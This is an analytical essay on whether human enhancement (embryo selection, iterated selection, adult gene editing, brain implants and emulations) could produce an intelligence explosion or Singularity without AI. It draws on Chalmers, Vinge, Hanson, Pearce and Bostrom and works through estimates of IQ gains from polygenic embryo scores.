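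Chalmers points out that the standard method of creating human-level intelligence is biological reproduction, which is "not obviously extendible" because improving the method does not necessarily produce more intelligent children. He allows that genetic engineering might change this. He also describes brain enhancement as a separate path to greater-than-human intelligence that does not require AI first. Enhancement might use genes, drugs, surgery or education. It might also add computers to the brain, or surround the brain with tools so good that the whole system far exceeds an unaided brain.

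Enhanced people would still be human, at least at first, which raises a small difficulty about whether they could ever have greater-than-human intelligence. Chalmers avoids this by defining greater-than-human intelligence relative to current humans. He also stipulates that enhanced systems with nonbiological parts count as artificial, so a person with sufficiently good implants would be an AI+. His argument for a Singularity through AI therefore already includes part of the argument for one through human enhancement.

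The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the extension premise because no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that a small, finite extension is enough, because once a method carries intelligence past the human maximum, the more intelligent minds can look for new methods. Genetics or implants would therefore only have to raise human intelligence some distance beyond Newton's.

Hanson suggested that even larger gains need no special technology, because scores on intelligence tests already rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers replied that this would add perhaps 90 points in 300 years, which he thought might at best bring people to AI+, but not to AI++. The estimate assumes that the trend continues for three centuries and that the scores measure the relevant ability. Even so, Chalmers was prepared to grant the extension premise, at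 least for argument's sake, on the basis of ordinary social change.

The amplification premise is much harder to defend for people than for machines. Improving human beings is partly an intellectual activity, as designing machines is, but it also requires experiments, volunteers and time. An enhanced geneticist's intelligence would help her develop ideas about the brain more than it would shorten the time needed to test them.

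Chalmers reports that a teacher in Berkeley once offered him a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could train still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that anyone knows how to train a superteacher. He also doubts that the proportionality thesis holds for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and brain capacity will eventually limit what any teacher can achieve.

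If education is a form of enhancement, as Chalmers allows, this is more than a parody. It is the human version of the argument, with teaching as the method, and it shows how that version can fail. Genetic enhancement has a better chance because it might raise the brain's capacity, whereas teaching has to work within it. But genetic enhancement would still have to raise that capacity repeatedly.

The easiest improvements may also run out first. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more money and labour into semiconductor research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad uses this decline to argue against a rapid explosion of machine intelligence. Enhanced geneticists might face the same problem once they had found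 the simplest ways to improve a brain.

Chalmers agrees that an enhanced person might discover methods of enhancement that we could not, leading to a series of ever more intelligent systems. But he expects the speed of biological processing and the architecture of the brain to limit those systems as long as they keep a biological core. He therefore suspects that this kind of enhancement would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". Later stages would replace the biological core or start over with a different kind of system.

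Time is also a problem if "soon after" keeps its ordinary meaning. Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase in intelligence as an example of what superintelligence might require. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, that increase would take 49 generations, or more than 1,200 years at 25 years per generation.

Defeaters could also interfere with human enhancement at more points. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle to an explosion of machine intelligence. If the first AI+ were determined, it might be enough to overcome that obstacle on its own. Each round of human enhancement needs new parents who want an enhanced child or new adults who want the operation, as well as a government that permits it.

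The human argument is therefore reasonably strong through premise 2 but doubtful after that. If enhancement stops at an intelligence slightly above Newton's, the result may satisfy Vinge's definition but not Chalmers's.

### How much more intelligent is superhuman?

Even Vinge's definition works only if one can tell when a mind has become superhuman. Vinge made this difficult by counting better access to information as a gain over natural intelligence. Writing, libraries and search engines all improve access to information. If these count, every literate society has used technology to increase its intelligence, and the Singularity began with the invention of writing.

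His later remarks don't clarify the threshold. In the *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he said that humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He was arguing that many people should benefit from intelligence amplification, but if the remark is applied to the threshold, it means that something greater than human already exists.

Vinge's standard is the most intelligent human who has lived without enhancement. Newton had books, paper and algebra, so if these count as enhancements, he doesn't qualify, and the standard becomes the most intelligent person who lived before writing. A clerk with a search engine may not match Newton, but many schoolchildren with calculators might meet this lower standard.

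The best fix is to compare enhanced humans with people at a specified date. Chalmers uses current human standards, and Vinge's 2005 talk refers to intellect that surpasses "present-day humans". The people in the baseline keep the tools of their time, so a new technology counts only for what it adds. This excludes writing as an enhancement, but the result depends on the date chosen. Someone using a baseline of 1400 might say that printing and modern mathematics produced superhuman scholars. A dated baseline also doesn't specify how far enhanced humans must surpass it.

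The lowest plausible threshold for a Singularity is intelligence above that of any past human. An embryo clinic could in principle pass it by producing one person very slightly more intelligent than Newton. But people more intelligent than anyone before them have been born naturally many times, and history usually continued much as before. It is hard to see why the next such person should end the human era if a clinic was involved. A threshold this low makes the Singularity possible without AI, but also makes it unimportant. A few thousand such people would matter more, though much of their effect would come from their number.

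A higher threshold is the ability to do what no unaided group of humans could. This excludes the lone record-breaker, whose discoveries a good university department could probably match. It also excludes a company that builds an airliner, since the company is a group of ordinary humans with ordinary tools. A network would pass only if it solved problems that no group could solve without it.

The difficulty is that large groups with unlimited time can do a great deal. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks the gap between this being and us would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog. But a group of humans has already matched what it did, so the threshold has to include a time limit for such a being to pass it.

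Enhanced humans with brains of ordinary speed could not qualify that way. They would need what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, describes this as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Speed superintelligence does the same things faster, and collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. The differences matter even for a task as simple as finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it ten times as quickly, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

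Several thousand people far more intelligent than Newton might well have ideas that no committee of ordinary physicists would reach. This would be very hard to prove, because nobody can show what a committee might have thought of given another century. Even so, this threshold fits the imagined society best, and it excludes search engines but not biologically enhanced humans.

The highest threshold is a gap like the one between humans and other animals. It matches Vinge's favourite analogy and his prediction of a world as different from our past "as we humans are from the lower animals", and it would certainly make the Singularity important. Most enhancement would fall far short of it, and so might the society of super-Newtons, if its members were only better at what people already do. But the threshold does not restrict the Singularity to machines, since evolution produced the gap between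 chimpanzees and humans, and both have biological brains.

Vinge expected superhuman minds to make progress harder to understand, which suggests deciding the question by whether ordinary people could follow the new work with patient teaching. Newton's schoolmates could have learned a fair amount of his mathematics this way, but a dog could never learn calculus. If enhanced scientists were to us as Newton was to his schoolmates, their work would be difficult but not beyond us. It would prove little if most people couldn't follow it, since most people can't follow today's physics either.

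Hanson doubted that any mind would be impossible for us to understand. He argued that a creature with human-level cognition can understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Vinge had no decisive answer and relied on his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable. If Hanson is right, neither enhanced humans nor machines would produce the kind of progress that Vinge expected.

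## Could human enhancement feed on itself?

For human enhancement to start an intelligence explosion, the children it made more intelligent would have to grow up and design a better enhancement, and the people who benefited from that one would have to design a better one again. In *SRG 4*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader rewrote Good's argument to replace the machine that designs machines with an "ultraintelligent person" who improves people. Another reader answered that an ultraintelligent wasp might far surpass all other wasps intellectually and still be unable to build a simple computer. Similarly, the best geneticist in history might surpass all her colleagues without knowing how to produce anyone more intelligent than herself.

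If she does know how, the speed of the process depends on how much more intelligent each round makes people (the gain) and how long it takes before those people can work on the next round (the cycle time).

### Gain and cycle time

Suppose the first round of enhancement takes two years, and each later round takes half as long as the one before because more intelligent designers work faster. The rounds then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. The first four take three years and nine months, and the total never reaches four years, however many rounds follow. If each round made the designers 10% more intelligent, their intelligence would pass every finite level before the four years were up. No physical process could keep speeding up like this indefinitely, but intelligence might rise a great deal before the process reached a limit.

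The time saved in each round can be much smaller. In his 1998 criticism of Vinge, Hanson described an imaginary engineer that repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter. If the first improvement takes a year and each one shortens the next in proportion, the times add up to 101 years, so the engineer's intelligence would still become infinite in a finite time.

If each round of enhancement takes a human generation of 25 years, a century contains four rounds. A gain of 10% per round produces exponential growth, like compound interest, and makes people about 46% more intelligent after a hundred years. A gain of a fixed number of points per round produces linear growth. Growth could be faster than exponential only if the percentage gain kept rising, and it could rise only once per generation.

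In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which can be slow. When operators raise a reactor's power, each fission triggers, on average, very slightly more than one other. The reactor does not explode, because some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going appear only seconds later. A self-sustaining process can therefore be slow enough to control if its cycle time is long.

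### The gain from one round of embryo selection

Embryo selection is a good test case because one can calculate the gain. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of height, to which a single variant adds 0.1 to 1 millimetre.

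The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with a randomly chosen one, is

expected gain = E(n) × s

where n is the number of embryos and s is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of their predicted IQs. E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. With ten embryos and a spread of 7.5 points, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points.

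This is the central example in Shulman and Bostrom (2014), *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. A blog post about the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), reports that Shulman and Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points, simulated ten million couples and found the same 11.5-point gain from choosing one embryo in ten. The gap between the highest and lowest of the ten is about 23 points, twice that gain.

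The spread of 7.5 is an assumption about how good the scores will become. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, and the embryos of one couple have only half as much genetic variance as the population does. If a score explains a share R² of the population's variation in IQ, its spread among sibling embryos is

s = 15 × √(R²/2)

A spread of 7.5 therefore requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. No score came close to that in 2014. A contributor to *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos using the genetic results of 2013 would add less than three points.

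### What the scores of 2025 and 2026 would add

A genetic score that predicts IQ well among strangers may predict it poorly among siblings. Strangers differ in their upbringing as well as their genes, and a variant may predict high IQ merely because it is common in prosperous families. Embryo clinics compare genomes from a single family, so researchers have to test the scores on siblings, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. *Developmental Correlates of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment* found that a score based on years of education lost about half its power to predict cognitive ability when researchers compared fraternal twins, while a score based on cognitive ability lost less.

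*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, reports that the best polygenic score then available explained 4.9% of the variation in IQ. By the formula, that would give a gain of 3.6 points from ten embryos. The essay takes 14%, a figure from a large study of siblings, as the most that any score of this kind could explain, and its simulation then gives a gain of about 6 points. For comparison, it says that a person's IQ result typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test within a month.

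*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a better polygenic score, tested on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Among unrelated people, those with a polygenic score one standard deviation higher did 0.406 standard deviations better on a reasoning test, on average. Within families the figure was 0.355. Squaring 0.355 gives an R² of about 12.6%, for which the formula gives a gain of 5.8 points.

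The paper argues that this estimate is too low because the reasoning test is unreliable. The test has 13 questions and takes only a few minutes, and people's scores on two attempts correlate at just 0.61. Embryo selection would change a child's ability but not their luck on test day. The paper therefore divides 0.355 by the square root of the test's reliability, which gives 0.456 and raises the estimated gain to 7.4 points.

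| Basis of the estimate | Variation explained (R²) | Spread among embryos | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Best earlier score, according to the sceptical essay | 4.9% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| The essay's ceiling for such scores | 14% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| UK Biobank siblings, uncorrected | 12.6% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| UK Biobank siblings, corrected for test error | 20.8% | 4.8 | 7.4 |
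| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 4.6 | 7.1 |

The corrected figure is above the supposed ceiling, but the ceiling also comes from brief, noisy tests, so the same correction would raise it. The correction is reasonable in principle, but its size depends on the assumed reliability of the test. In a smaller American sample of 736 sibling pairs, who took a much longer set of tests, the corrected figure was 0.408, which gives 6.7 points.

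A harder problem is that outsiders can't check how good the score is. The researchers' company sells it, and they withheld the details of how they built it. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the study for that reason. The editor published it but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the score's accuracy. The researchers also tested a score built from public data, to show that their conclusions about siblings didn't depend on their product.

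In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics calculated a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Choosing the embryo with the highest prediction over an average one gives a gain of 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives for a score that explains 19% of the variation. An earlier company, Heliospect, offered a similar service, and *How to Make Superbabies* puts its benefit at 3 to 7 points.

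Professional bodies object to selling such predictions. Porneso reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that there was too little evidence that polygenic screening of embryos predicts accurately, is safe or helps patients. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, concluded in September 2026 that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that the company was offering to predict intelligence and screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

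The watchdog could be right even if the average gain is 7 points, because among thousands of couples, many could still choose an embryo that turns out less intelligent than one of the others would have. Nobody has yet measured the result directly, since the estimates come from existing siblings, not from children whose parents selected them as embryos. Ten healthy embryos is also optimistic, and with five, the Nucleus score would add about 5.4 points.

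Small gains could still matter if everybody had them. If the population's average IQ rose by 7 points and the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would have IQs above 145. That might speed up science noticeably, which fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that embryo selection alone could have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

### How many rounds to a superhuman mind?

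IQ is a ranking expressed in points. On a bell curve, about one person in 80 billion would have an IQ of 200, and 80 billion is close to the number of people who have ever lived. An IQ of 200 can therefore serve as a rough marker for superhuman intelligence, although no test could confirm that anyone had reached it.

At 7.1 points per generation, an average family would need 14 generations, or about 350 years, to gain 100 points. With the nearly perfect score that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, it would need nine, or 225 years. Both estimates assume that every generation gains at least as much as the first.

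So far, the gains accumulate without feedback. The same clinic could carry out all 14 rounds without anyone in the family studying genetics. Feedback begins when the more intelligent descendants improve the method, but embryo selection leaves them little to improve. A better score could raise the gain from 7.1 to 11.5 points. If they also found a way to choose from a thousand embryos instead of ten, the gain would rise to about 24 points. After that, even a brilliant geneticist could gain little more by choosing among one couple's embryos, and would have to invent a different method.

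Shulman and Bostrom discuss one such method, iterated embryo selection. Technicians would select the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into sperm and eggs. They would combine these to make new embryos and then start again. Each round would take six months or less, because nobody has to grow up and have children in between. Ten rounds would take about five years and could add 115 points with the assumed score, or 71 with a score like Nucleus's, if the gains did not shrink.

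*New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow, suggests that this may be the only kind of enhancement besides brain emulation powerful enough to change the prospects for safe AI. According to *iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle appears to be making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells.

Iterated selection shortens a generation of breeding from about 25 years to six months. It shortens the cycle of an intelligence explosion much less, because the intermediate generations are embryos, which can't do research. The same scientists, with the same data and ideas, would carry out all ten rounds before implanting an embryo. The child would then need another 25 years or so to become a scientist, so one full cycle would take about 30 years. The method offers a very large gain in each cycle,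 perhaps enough to produce superhuman people in the first.

The gains would probably shrink, however, because selection uses up the genetic differences it works on. Crossing close relatives also brings harmful recessive genes together, so Shulman and Bostrom thought that the process would have to start with many donors or use much of its selective power to remove those genes. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them, and fewer couples might want such children.

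The sceptical essay on embryo selection also describes an unexplained finding that could matter over several generations. In one study, the direct effects of genes on a child's cognitive ability were negatively correlated, at −0.59, with the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. Taken at face value, this means that variants that help a child tend to go with worse results in the next generation when the parents carry them, so part of the gain might be lost. According to the essay, it is more likely that researchers don't yet understand what their scores measure. Either possibility is a reason to be cautious about adding up the gains from ten rounds.

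Cloning shows that one large gain need not lead to another. *Embryo selection*, an online analysis, estimates that cloning an exceptional donor could immediately raise a trait by three to four standard deviations, or 45 to 60 points in the case of IQ. But a clone can't be expected to exceed the donor, so cloning the clone should produce no further gain.

### IQ beyond the tested range

Adding up the gains assumes that each further step in the genetic score raises intelligence by the same amount. This seems to be true within the ordinary range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a straight-line relationship across the whole distribution. People three standard deviations above the average score were one to two standard deviations ahead in adult cognitive and educational outcomes.

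A gain of 100 points would lie far outside that range. Even with the nearly perfect score, each standard deviation of the genetic score is worth about 10.6 IQ points, so the child would have to be more than nine standard deviations above the average. No human has had such a genome, so the human data can't show what its effects would be. Animal and plant breeders have often taken a trait well beyond its original range, so the idea isn't absurd, but variants that each help a little in an ordinary brain might interfere with one another when thousands occur together.

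The scores also depend on time and place. Porneso points out that researchers derive them from earlier generations, and gives the example of a hypothetical score for educational achievement derived from women in the 16th century, which would predict nothing about education today. An intelligence explosion would make this problem worse, because each generation would change the schools, the work and perhaps the diet of the next. Geneticists would have to keep collecting new data on enhanced people, and each time they would have to wait for those people to grow up.

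It is also unclear how much the extra IQ points would help in research. SRG 4 cites evidence that differences in ability predict career outcomes even among students in the top 1% for mathematics, so higher intelligence apparently remains useful at the top of the tested range. But it leaves open how much better a person with an IQ of 150 is at genetics than one with an IQ of 120. A reader adds that someone who scored far above von Neumann on every test would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field. If making better brains requires the combined knowledge of many fields, an intelligence explosion would need a large community of enhanced people, and one superhuman geneticist might make little difference.

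### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce accepts that inherited enhancement would be "a comparatively slow process", taking hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He expects parents to begin by screening embryos and later to design them, with each more intelligent generation improving the next. He describes this as a momentous break in history but "not a BioSingularity". The arithmetic of embryo selection suggests roughly the same.

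Pearce's case for an explosion depends on adults editing their own genes. He expects gene therapy to develop into genetic enhancement later this century, and people he calls biohackers to rewrite single genes at first, then clusters, and eventually hundreds at a time. A woman who made herself more intelligent at thirty could use that intelligence to plan her next change at thirty-one. Because she would not need to have children to make the next improvement, each cycle might take a year or less instead of decades. Pearce thinks biohackers could also grow new neurons and reshape the skull to make room for a larger brain.

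Pearce acknowledges that such edits can have side effects. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learned faster, but they were also more sensitive to pain. He imagines a person who copies the change and then adds a variant of another gene to reduce the pain. That second change may have its own side effects, and the number of things to consider soon becomes unmanageable. He expects software to help. Most biohackers would use convenient editing tools without understanding the genetic code in detail, just as most people use computers without reading machine code.

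The argument is weakest on how biohackers would know what had worked. Pearce says that properly controlled trials of such changes in people would take decades, and might be impossible because everybody except an identical twin is genetically unique. He expects biohackers to go ahead without trials, which would avoid the delay but also lose most of the evidence. If a person's IQ score typically varies by 8 points between tests, a single volunteer's scores could not show whether an edit had added 2 points. Biohackers could pool their results, but they would need large numbers of people making the same change, and some harms would take years to appear.

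Editing an adult also seems to offer less than editing an embryo. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which generally favors enhancement, puts the optimistic ceiling for adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Many of the relevant genes are no longer active in an adult brain, and the periods when they would have shaped learning are over. The edits also don't reach every cell, and the editing tools damage DNA. Biological enhancement therefore tends to offer either large gains or short cycles, while an intelligence explosion needs both.

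Pearce suggests a possible way round this. If computers could simulate the effects of a genetic change accurately enough, biohackers could test thousands of changes before trying one. He expects them to use "narrow" AI, and perhaps quantum computers, in a "positive feedback loop of mutual enhancement" between people and machines. This might work, but the fast part of the process would run on the computers. How fast people improved would depend on how good the simulations were, and predicting how thousands of genes shape human thought would itself be a remarkable achievement.

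### Yudkowsky's slow and fast loops

Yudkowsky distinguished a slow and a fast form of feedback in his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion. In the slow form, a stage he called the "Horizon", intelligence produces technology, which produces more intelligence. This stage begins with the first mind that surpasses human beings in at least one area, and he thought it could last for a generation. The fast form, "Transcend", begins when a mind can directly rewrite itself. He expected this to happen in software and thought the whole process might take a fraction of a second.

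Enhanced humans belong mainly to the slow stage. A geneticist who wants to improve the human brain has to understand it, develop a treatment, persuade people to accept it and wait for the results, while a program that rewrites its own code can run the new version at once. Yudkowsky thought enhanced humans might also help start the fast stage, because specialists with surgically altered brains might be able to write a self-improving AI if ordinary programmers couldn't.

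He wrote as if this happens to every civilisation in the universe, and offered no evidence for any of these durations. The distinction is still useful and doesn't depend on them. He said that runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity in either form. By that standard, enhanced humans could produce one, but only if each round of enhancement led to enough further improvement for the process to speed up instead of dying out.

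Pearce's biohackers are meant to move human beings from the slow form to the fast one, since they too would rewrite themselves. But a person who edits her genes still has to wait for her cells to make new proteins and for her brain to change, and she can't save a copy of herself to restore if the edit fails.

### Do the easy gains come first?

Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. The engineer who works 1% faster after each improvement reaches infinite intelligence in 101 years only if every improvement is as easy as the last. If each is 1% harder than the last, the extra intelligence only offsets the extra difficulty, so every improvement takes a year and intelligence grows by a steady 1% a year. If each is 2% harder, each improvement takes longer than the one before, and the hundredth takes more than two and a half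 years.

Hanson gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get better at a job more and more slowly. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, which Hanson explained by saying that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

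The Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores, is another of his examples. The rise was steady, whereas one might expect it to have accelerated if intelligence fed strongly on itself. SRG 4 notes that it may now be ending. One reader there estimated that falling lead levels in the blood of American children added perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Removing lead has raised scores little since then, because little lead remains. The gains from better nutrition and smaller families may have shrunk in a similar way.

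This evidence is relevant but weak. The rise is a poor test of this kind of feedback because it probably came mostly from better living conditions, not from more intelligent people working out how to raise intelligence. Researchers also disagree about how much of it reflects greater general ability rather than familiarity with the kind of puzzle in the tests. If people did not become much more capable, it is not surprising that progress did not accelerate.

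Hanson also argued that a single rise in intelligence should cause a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects one enhanced generation to start an explosion. A jump in every generation would produce continuing growth, but it would be slow because generations are long. If each generation's enhancement raised output by 20%, and a generation lasted 25 years, this would add only about 0.7% a year.

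More objected in the same discussion that even very fast human-level minds would have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used it to produce a higher level. This argument is weaker when applied to people more intelligent than any cognitive scientist so far, and More granted that superintelligence should make the next step easier. But he doubted that the step would be quick. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought very large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

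His point about experiments applies especially to biological enhancement. Suppose that in each round of enhancement, geneticists spend five years on theory and laboratory work, then wait 25 years for the children to grow up. If the geneticists became intelligent enough to finish their work in a day, the round would still take 25 years, only a sixth less than before.

More intelligent scientists could shorten the wait by choosing better experiments. For example, they could test the children at age ten and use the results to select the next embryos, which would more than halve the time needed to learn whether a method works. Ordinary or already enhanced adults could then improve the method faster. But the ten-year-olds would still need to grow up before their own greater intelligence could contribute.

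## Do brain emulations, implants and human-AI teams count as AI?

Unlike enhanced children, a brain emulation would not have to grow up. If engineers could scan an experienced geneticist's brain and run it on a computer, they could start a hundred copies the same day, and better hardware would make all of them think faster. Emulation therefore looks more likely than any other way of building on human minds to produce an intelligence explosion. But this would be a Singularity without AI only if an emulation does not count as AI, and writers disagree about that.

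Chalmers counts a working brain emulation as AI. He lists emulation among the ways people might first create AI, alongside machine learning and artificial evolution. Because he measures intelligence by behaviour, a computer that reproduces a human brain's behaviour closely enough has human-level intelligence, even if engineers copied its design from a person's brain.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 essay collection, Eden, Moor and colleagues put emulations on the human side instead. Their introduction even cites Chalmers's paper as an example.

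### Two scenarios

The editors of the collection divide hypotheses about the Singularity into two very different scenarios. In the AI scenario, accelerating progress in computing produces superintelligent agents, which they call "software-based synthetic minds". These minds improve themselves in a runaway process, with each generation more intelligent than the last and quicker to arrive. In the posthuman scenario, enhancement technologies, above all those that amplify human thinking, lead to a new race that overcomes human physical and mental limits, including ageing, disease and death. Some contributors, such as Pearce, expect posthumans to keep a biological core. Others expect researchers to reverse-engineer human brains and run them as uploads.

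Either scenario could be a Singularity by the editors' definition, which requires accelerating change and a break in history but does not specify what the new minds are made of.

An emulation is software, so it would fit the editors' description of the AI scenario rather well. They seem to group it with the posthumans because it comes from a human brain. Contributor Randal Koene argues that intelligent minds are autonomous, so emulations may develop values that people find alien. But he hopes human values will still play a large part in emulations, because these minds will originate from our own brains.

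The division fits the literature less well than the editors suggest. They cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the AI scenario, but three of the four routes to superhuman intelligence it describes involve people. They also put David Roden's essay in the posthuman part of the book, although it is about superintelligent minds "whether artificial or of biological origin".

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) kept the AI and posthuman scenarios and added that writers often describe the first as a catastrophe and usually describe the second as a utopia. Eden thought that mixing them up had caused "endless confusion". He is probably right, but the expected outcome is a poor way to tell them apart, because an emulation with alien values would not produce a utopia even though it came from a human brain.

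Chalmers classifies an emulation by what it is and does now, while the editors classify it by its history. If researchers combined scans of a thousand volunteers into one simulated brain that matched none of them, Chalmers would call it AI. It would have human origins, but it seems odd to call it posthuman, since no human being would have become more intelligent or lived on in it. Chatbots also have human origins in a loose sense, because they learned from human writing. To separate emulations from chatbots, the editors would have to mean something narrower by "human origins", such as copying the structure of a particular person's brain.

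A plain emulation would not produce a Singularity under either classification, because it would be only as intelligent as the person it came from. Chalmers points out that emulation is not clearly a method that people can extend to reach greater intelligence, since beyond a certain point a better emulation is more accurate but no more intelligent. Emulations might still help by running on faster hardware, working in large groups or showing researchers how human thinking works. Engineers could also modify them, but then the gain in intelligence would come from the modifications, and each one would make the emulation less like the person it copied.

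### Kurzweil's merger

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with their technology, and that there would be no difference between human and machine after the Singularity, which he dated to 2045. "Singularity" in Kurzweil's sense can simply mean this merger, as it does in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024).

Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), repeats the prediction. According to ZME Science, he expects interfaces, perhaps using tiny robots in the brain's capillaries, to let people increase their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Natural and cybernetic intelligence would then be "rolled into one". In a passage quoted in Nautilus, he writes that AIs will become part of us, so that "it is we who will be doing those things".

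That conclusion needs more support. A company that buys a laboratory can say that it now does the laboratory's research, but the purchase doesn't make anyone at head office a better chemist. Similarly, connecting a person to a far more intelligent system doesn't by itself make her more intelligent. Whether she becomes more intelligent depends on how closely she and the system work together, and on whether she can follow its reasoning or only receives its answers.

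The size of the predicted gain makes it harder to decide whether a merged mind counts as AI. If the brain stays the same and hardware supplies the rest, a millionfold increase in intelligence would make biological thought about a millionth of the total. In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. A merged mind might feel like a single person, but it could lose its biological part and be almost as intelligent as before.

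Eden treats the merger as intelligence amplification, but in Kurzweil's forecast human-level AI comes before the merger. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, machine sentience was always "a mile marker, not an endgame" for Kurzweil. His Singularity ends with enhanced people, but he describes strong AI as a stage on the way there, so his forecast is a poor example of a Singularity without AI.

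### A person whose implant takes over

A hypothetical geneticist, Maria, gets a brain implant at forty. At first it only helps her remember papers. By fifty, it also does her calculations and suggests experiments, and when her doctors switch it off for a check-up, she works about half as well. By sixty, the implant does nearly everything, her neurons supply little besides her wishes, and no unenhanced scientist can match her. This could be described as either a woman reaching superhuman intelligence or an AI being built and put in her head.

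Four criteria might decide between these descriptions. The table also applies them to an emulation of Maria's whole brain.

| Criterion | Implant at forty | Implant at sixty | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin in a human life | Human | Human | Human |
| Material | AI, if any artificial part is enough | AI | AI |
| Continuity of the person | Human | Depends on what a person is | Depends on what a person is, and perhaps on whether her brain survives |
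| Whether the added part could act alone | Human | AI, if it could do her work without her brain | AI |

The weakness of classifying Maria by origin is that the classification never changes. If her last neurons died and the implant kept running for a thousand years, replacing every part of itself, the result would still have begun as a human life and so would be classified the same way.

Classifying by material has the opposite fault under Chalmers's rule, which counts people with nonbiological parts in their cognitive systems as artificial. Maria would be artificial at forty because of a memory aid. Chalmers also includes "technologically extended minds", which rely on tools outside the skull, so a man who depends on his phone's calendar might qualify. He adopts the rule to simplify his argument, and it works well enough for that. One could instead call Maria an AI once more than half of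 her thinking is artificial, but the difference between 49% and 51% is unimportant. Biological material doesn't guarantee a human being either. If biologists designed a new brain and grew it in a tank, it would contain no electronics, but it would not be an enhancement of any existing person.

Philosophers have long disputed what makes someone the same person over time. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the customer is essentially her brain, Merge kills her, because it replaces her brain with AI components. If she is a soul, she survives only if the soul stays with the altered brain. On a psychological theory, she survives because her memories, beliefs and character carry over, though a radical enhancement might change them too much for her to remain the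 same person. Some philosophers think there is no self, which would mean there was never a person who could survive.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, is more hopeful about gradual replacement. He describes tiny robots that each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until a computer does all the processing. The patient behaves as she would have anyway and still says she is conscious. Chalmers finds it most plausible that she stays fully conscious. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have to end it. If it faded gradually, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while otherwise thinking normally. He is also reasonably confident that she would survive as the same person. He is unsure about destructive uploading, in which technicians destroy the brain to scan it.

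Chalmers's argument about consciousness applies to an implant that copies what neurons do, and such an implant would not make Maria more intelligent. An implant that made her superhuman would have to do something her neurons never did. Her behaviour would then change, so the argument would no longer directly show that her experience stayed the same.

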